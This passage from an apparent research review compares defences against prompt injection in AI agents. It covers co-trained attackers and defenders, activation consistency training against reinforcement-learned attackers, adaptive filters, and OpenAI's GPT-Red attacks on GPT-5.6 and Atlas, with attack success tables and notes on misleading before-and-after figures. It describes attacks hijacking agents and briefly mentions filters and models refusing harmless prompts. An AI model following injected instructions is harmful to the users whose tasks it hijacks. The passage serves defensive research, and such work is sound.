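| Co-trained, past opponents too | 4.4 | 25.8 | 54.8 |
| The same, then demonstrations | 0.4 | 0.2 | 76.2 |

The co-trained agents used PPO, a policy gradient method in which a second network predicts future reward, so the PPO row is the right comparison. On fixed templates the static and co-trained agents were about equal. Under adaptive attack, co-training lowered the ASR by another five points and raised safe completion by eight. That is a real advantage, though smaller than the nine-point difference between the two learning algorithms on the same fixed templates. (The GRPO agent came from an early checkpoint, so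 the algorithm may not explain all of that difference.)

The largest drop came from supervised training. Zhang and colleagues had their co-trained attackers attack two stronger models, kept the runs in which those models resisted and finished the task, and trained the agent to imitate them. One of the two teachers, GLM-5.2, had an ASR of only 0.4% itself. To find out what co-training contributed, they varied the starting agent and the source of the demonstrations, with the same teachers, amount of data and number of updates. The adaptive ASRs were:

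| Starting agent | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under co-trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| Co-trained | 9.0 | 0.25 |

Static training on a strong teacher's demonstrations beat co-training without demonstrations. The static agent, which learned to imitate good behaviour under fixed attacks, scored 15.0%, where lower is better, while the co-trained agent scored 25.8%. Co-training still helped when added to either kind of demonstration, by about six points each time.

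The top row is also relevant to the replay experiment that nobody has run for chat models. The co-trained attackers adapted to the teachers, not to the agent that later learned from the runs, but training on those runs still cut the agent's ASR from 15.0% to 6.0%. Part of the value of co-training therefore seems to be that it produces good attacks, which developers could reuse to train other models.

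Zhang and colleagues then froze the finished agent and kept training one of the co-trained attackers against it, which is close to the exploitability test. The attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%. This is encouraging, but the attacker shared the agent's base model, and it had very little reward to learn from because almost every attack failed. The Go attackers also stalled for long periods before they found a winning strategy.

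An unrelated attacker succeeded much more often. On the AgentLAB benchmark, where GPT-5.4 writes the attacks, the ASR was 37.4% for the original agent, 15.8% after co-training and 14.1% after the demonstrations. Co-training accounted for nearly all of this reduction. The demonstrations made the agent almost immune to attackers from its own training but hardly safer against GPT-5.4. The AgentLAB results don't include the agent trained on fixed templates.

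### Robustness or competence?

If researchers measure only task completion under attack, an agent can score higher just by getting better at the tasks. AdvSim2Real shows how large this effect can be. Hashmi and colleagues trained a 4B Qwen agent on form-filling tasks in a simulated web, where a language model predicts the next page. The first training stage had no injections. In the second, an attacker earned a reward only if its injection turned a run that had succeeded into a failure.

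Against three trained attackers, the agent's task completion rate rose from 48.1% to 54.3% after the first stage of training and to 57.5% after the second. The first stage included no injections but produced two-thirds of the improvement. The benefits of the two stages seem to overlap, because an agent that skipped the first stage reached 57.0%.

Kimi-K3, a much stronger model that took no part in training, could plant one injection per run. Training raised the agent's task completion under these attacks from 23.0% to 30.7%, compared with 81.3% for the trained agent when nobody attacked. Hashmi and colleagues did not measure whether the attacker achieved a goal of its own, and they did not train a control agent on fixed injections. The result shows that the whole procedure helps a little against a strong attacker not used in training, but it does not show that the gain comes from training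 against an attacker that learns.

### A static defence against an attacker trained to beat it

The opposite experiment trains the defence on stored attacks and lets only the test attacker learn. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, did this for five models that reason before they answer. Activation consistency training (ACT) takes pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an injection added. It makes the model's internal activations on the second match the original model's activations on the first:

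$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\left\|h_\theta(\text{injected})[\ell,t]-h_{\text{init}}(\text{clean})[\ell,t]\right\|^2.$$

Here $h[\ell,t]$ is the list of numbers, or activations, that layer $\ell$ produces at token $t$. The sum covers only the tokens that end both prompts, usually about six formatting tokens just before the model starts to reason. If the activations there match, the model should begin its reply as if the injection were absent. The comparison method, BCT, is ordinary supervised training on the original model's answers to the clean prompts. Both methods used the same 500 injected examples and 500 harmless ones.

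The test benchmark, AlpacaFarm, has four fixed types of attack, which don't adapt to the model. Shah and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker, a 1.5B model, against each defended version. The attacker can read the user's request and the accompanying data, but not the target's internals. It trained on about 19,200 attempts at 100 AlpacaFarm tasks, starting from hand-written examples and trying to improve on its own best earlier attempt. The researchers then tested it on 108 new tasks. In both tests, an attack succeeds if the reply begins with a set word. Each cell gives the static ASR and then the adaptive one, in percent.

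| Model | Undefended | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7 → 100 | 0.2 → 63.0 | 1.0 → 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8 → 96.3 | 0.7 → 59.3 | 2.5 → 94.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6 → 90.9 | 34.2 → 49.5 | 17.8 → 42.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3 → 100 | 39.3 → 37.0 | 27.6 → 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9 → 100 | 2.0 → 96.3 | 3.1 → 98.1 |

The static figures are averages over the attack types, while in the adaptive figures a task counts as broken if any of eight attempts works. The extra attempts explain only a small part of the gap. With a 0.7% chance per attempt, eight independent attempts would break about 5% of tasks, but the trained attacker broke 59.3%.

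On Qwen3-8B, the two defences scored within two points of each other on the static test but 35 points apart against the trained attacker. On GPT-OSS-20B, the trained attacker reversed their ranking. Against GPT-OSS-20B with ACT, however, the trained attacker did slightly worse in eight attempts than the fixed attacks did on average, so even 37.0% understates what a better attacker could do.

ACT held up much better against jailbreaks. Attackers trained in a similar way had up to 40 attempts per request and succeeded on at most 1% of requests for three of the five models, 14% for Qwen3-1.7B and 33% for Gemma. Shah and colleagues checked the models' usefulness mainly with MMLU, a test of general knowledge that does not measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests that look harmful.

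None of these comparisons includes a co-trained defender. *SecPO* (2026) comes a little closer by combining adversarial training with a new training loss for resisting injections. Its highest ASR under three adaptive attacks was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta SecAlign. The two differ in both loss and attacks, so the 81-point gap can't be attributed to either difference alone.

### Filters that adapt

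A filter is a separate program that inspects text and blocks it if it looks like an attack. Developers can replace a filter without retraining the model behind it. Filters vary widely in how well they work. PromptArmor uses a language model to find and remove injections. When Shah and colleagues used Qwen3-8B for this, it flagged only 21 to 32% of attacks. PromptArmor's developers report better results with stronger models.

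*DuoGuard* (2025) co-trains a multilingual filter with an attack generator. Wallace and colleagues note that its defender is a classifier rather than a general language model. The defender's job is easier in one respect, because it has to recognise attacks but doesn't have to complete users' tasks. DuoGuard adapts during training in the same sense as Self-RedTeam. The matching baseline would be the same classifier trained with a frozen generator.

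RLShield adapts in a different sense. Most detectors give a prompt $x$ a score $s(x)$ and block it if the score passes a fixed threshold. Tong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RLShield*, use reinforcement learning to choose a separate threshold $t(x)$ for each prompt. The rule is then to block when

$$s(x)>t(x),\quad\text{which is the same as}\quad s(x)-t(x)>0.$$

A threshold that varies with the prompt is equivalent to a new score with a fixed threshold of zero. The new score may be much better, but unless somebody keeps updating the system, an attacker can study it like any other fixed filter. Reinforcement learning trains the component that sets the threshold, but without an attacker that learns at the same time.

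Tong and colleagues compare RLShield with existing detectors, which they describe as relying on static components or fixed thresholds, and report an F1 score up to 7.3% higher. F1 combines the share of attacks caught (recall) with the share of blocked prompts that really were attacks (precision):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

A filter's F1 score depends on how common attacks are in the test. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless prompts has an F1 of 0.94 if half the prompts are attacks. If only one in a thousand is an attack, which is closer to ordinary use, F1 falls to 0.15 and about eleven of every twelve blocked prompts are harmless. A gain in F1 on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed filter would block harmless prompts.

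### What OpenAI reports about its products

Product developers also use reinforcement learning to train models against attacks. Wallace and colleagues write that developers usually reward a model for resisting attacks collected from human testers, prompted language models or real incidents, and cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. They argue that these collections are small, so models overfit to the attacks in them.

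OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the Atlas agent. The attacker can test an injection in a simulator before committing to it, and can read the agent's reasoning and actions, which outsiders can't see in full. The attacker found injections that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on these attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released both in one update. OpenAI published no attack success rate, number of attempts or static control. It said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and it still advises users to stay logged out of websites when the agent doesn't need their accounts.

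There are many more figures for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026 after training it on injections from an attacker called GPT-Red. The first two rows cover direct injections, which come from the user's own message and are meant to override the instructions of the company running the service.

| Test | Earlier model | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One class of direct injection that GPT-Red's predecessor discovered | about 95% succeed (GPT-5.1) | about 4% succeed |
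| All GPT-Red's direct injections | – | 0.05% succeed |
| GPT-Red attacking in a public contest's indirect scenarios | higher for each earlier version | under 4% succeed |
| Attacks, datasets and one whole domain kept out of training | – | 50 to 89% resisted |

The 0.05% is an average per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a thousand of them would still have about a 39% chance of success. GPT-Red was also GPT-5.6's training opponent, so the last row is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks. (Some of those failures are labelling errors, by Wallace and colleagues' account.)

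GPT-5.6 also resisted every stored attack that people had written for the contest, but this was an easier test than facing GPT-Red. When OpenAI repeated the contest against GPT-5.1, the human attacks succeeded in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red succeeded in 84%. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and didn't become more likely to refuse legitimate requests, but gives no figures.

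OpenAI has published something close to a matched static control, though not for a product. Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker: a frozen one, a frozen one that could test its attacks on the defender first, and one that learned through self-play. Robustness to held-out direct injections improved fastest and ended highest in the defender trained against the learning attacker. This supports co-training, and it comes from a developer with far more computing power than the academic groups. But the result covers only direct injections, and the learning attacker was presumably also the strongest of the three.

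OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-Red was a frozen attacker and the two models were not co-trained. The GPT-5.6 figures are therefore evidence that attacks from a very strong attacker are useful training material, but they don't show that the attacker has to keep learning while the product trains.

### Reading before-and-after figures

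Suppose a product's model follows 20% of injections and its filter misses half of the attacks that would succeed. If the two fail independently, the product's ASR is

$$0.20\times0.50=10\%.$$

An update halves the first figure and lowers the second to 20%, so the ASR falls from 10% to $0.10\times0.20=2\%$. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of two in this fivefold improvement, and the filter accounts for the remaining factor of 2.5. A reader who saw only the two ASRs couldn't separate these effects without also knowing the ASR of the new model with the old filter, or of the old model with the new filter. The Atlas update likewise changed the model and the safeguards together.

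The choice of attacks can exaggerate an improvement further. If 100 attacks each work half the time on both the old and the new model, a tester who tries each one once on the old model will see about 50 work. If the tester reruns only those 50 on the new model, about 25 will work. The success rate seems to have fallen from 100% to 50%, although the new model is no safer. Any comparison that starts from attacks that broke the last version has this bias. A tester can avoid it by making new attacks for each version, as OpenAI did when it had GPT-Red attack each model in turn.

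That comparison also left out system-level safeguards, so a better filter can't explain the result. But each version is a different model, and newer models can be harder to hijack for other reasons. In CoER's tests, adaptive injections succeeded 41.3% of the time against Qwen3.5-9B, 7.8% against the larger and newer Qwen3.6-27B and 0.8% against GPT-5.4, none of which had CoER's training. These models differ in size, age and their developers' safety training. The highest and lowest rates are about 40 points apart, while co-training and fixed templates differed by five points.

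Users need to know the combined effect of a product's defences, which before-and-after figures can measure well if the attacks are new, the number of attempts is the same, and someone also checks that the agent still does its job. These figures are much less useful to a developer deciding whether to pay for a learning attacker, unless there is a matched, statically trained control with the same filters.
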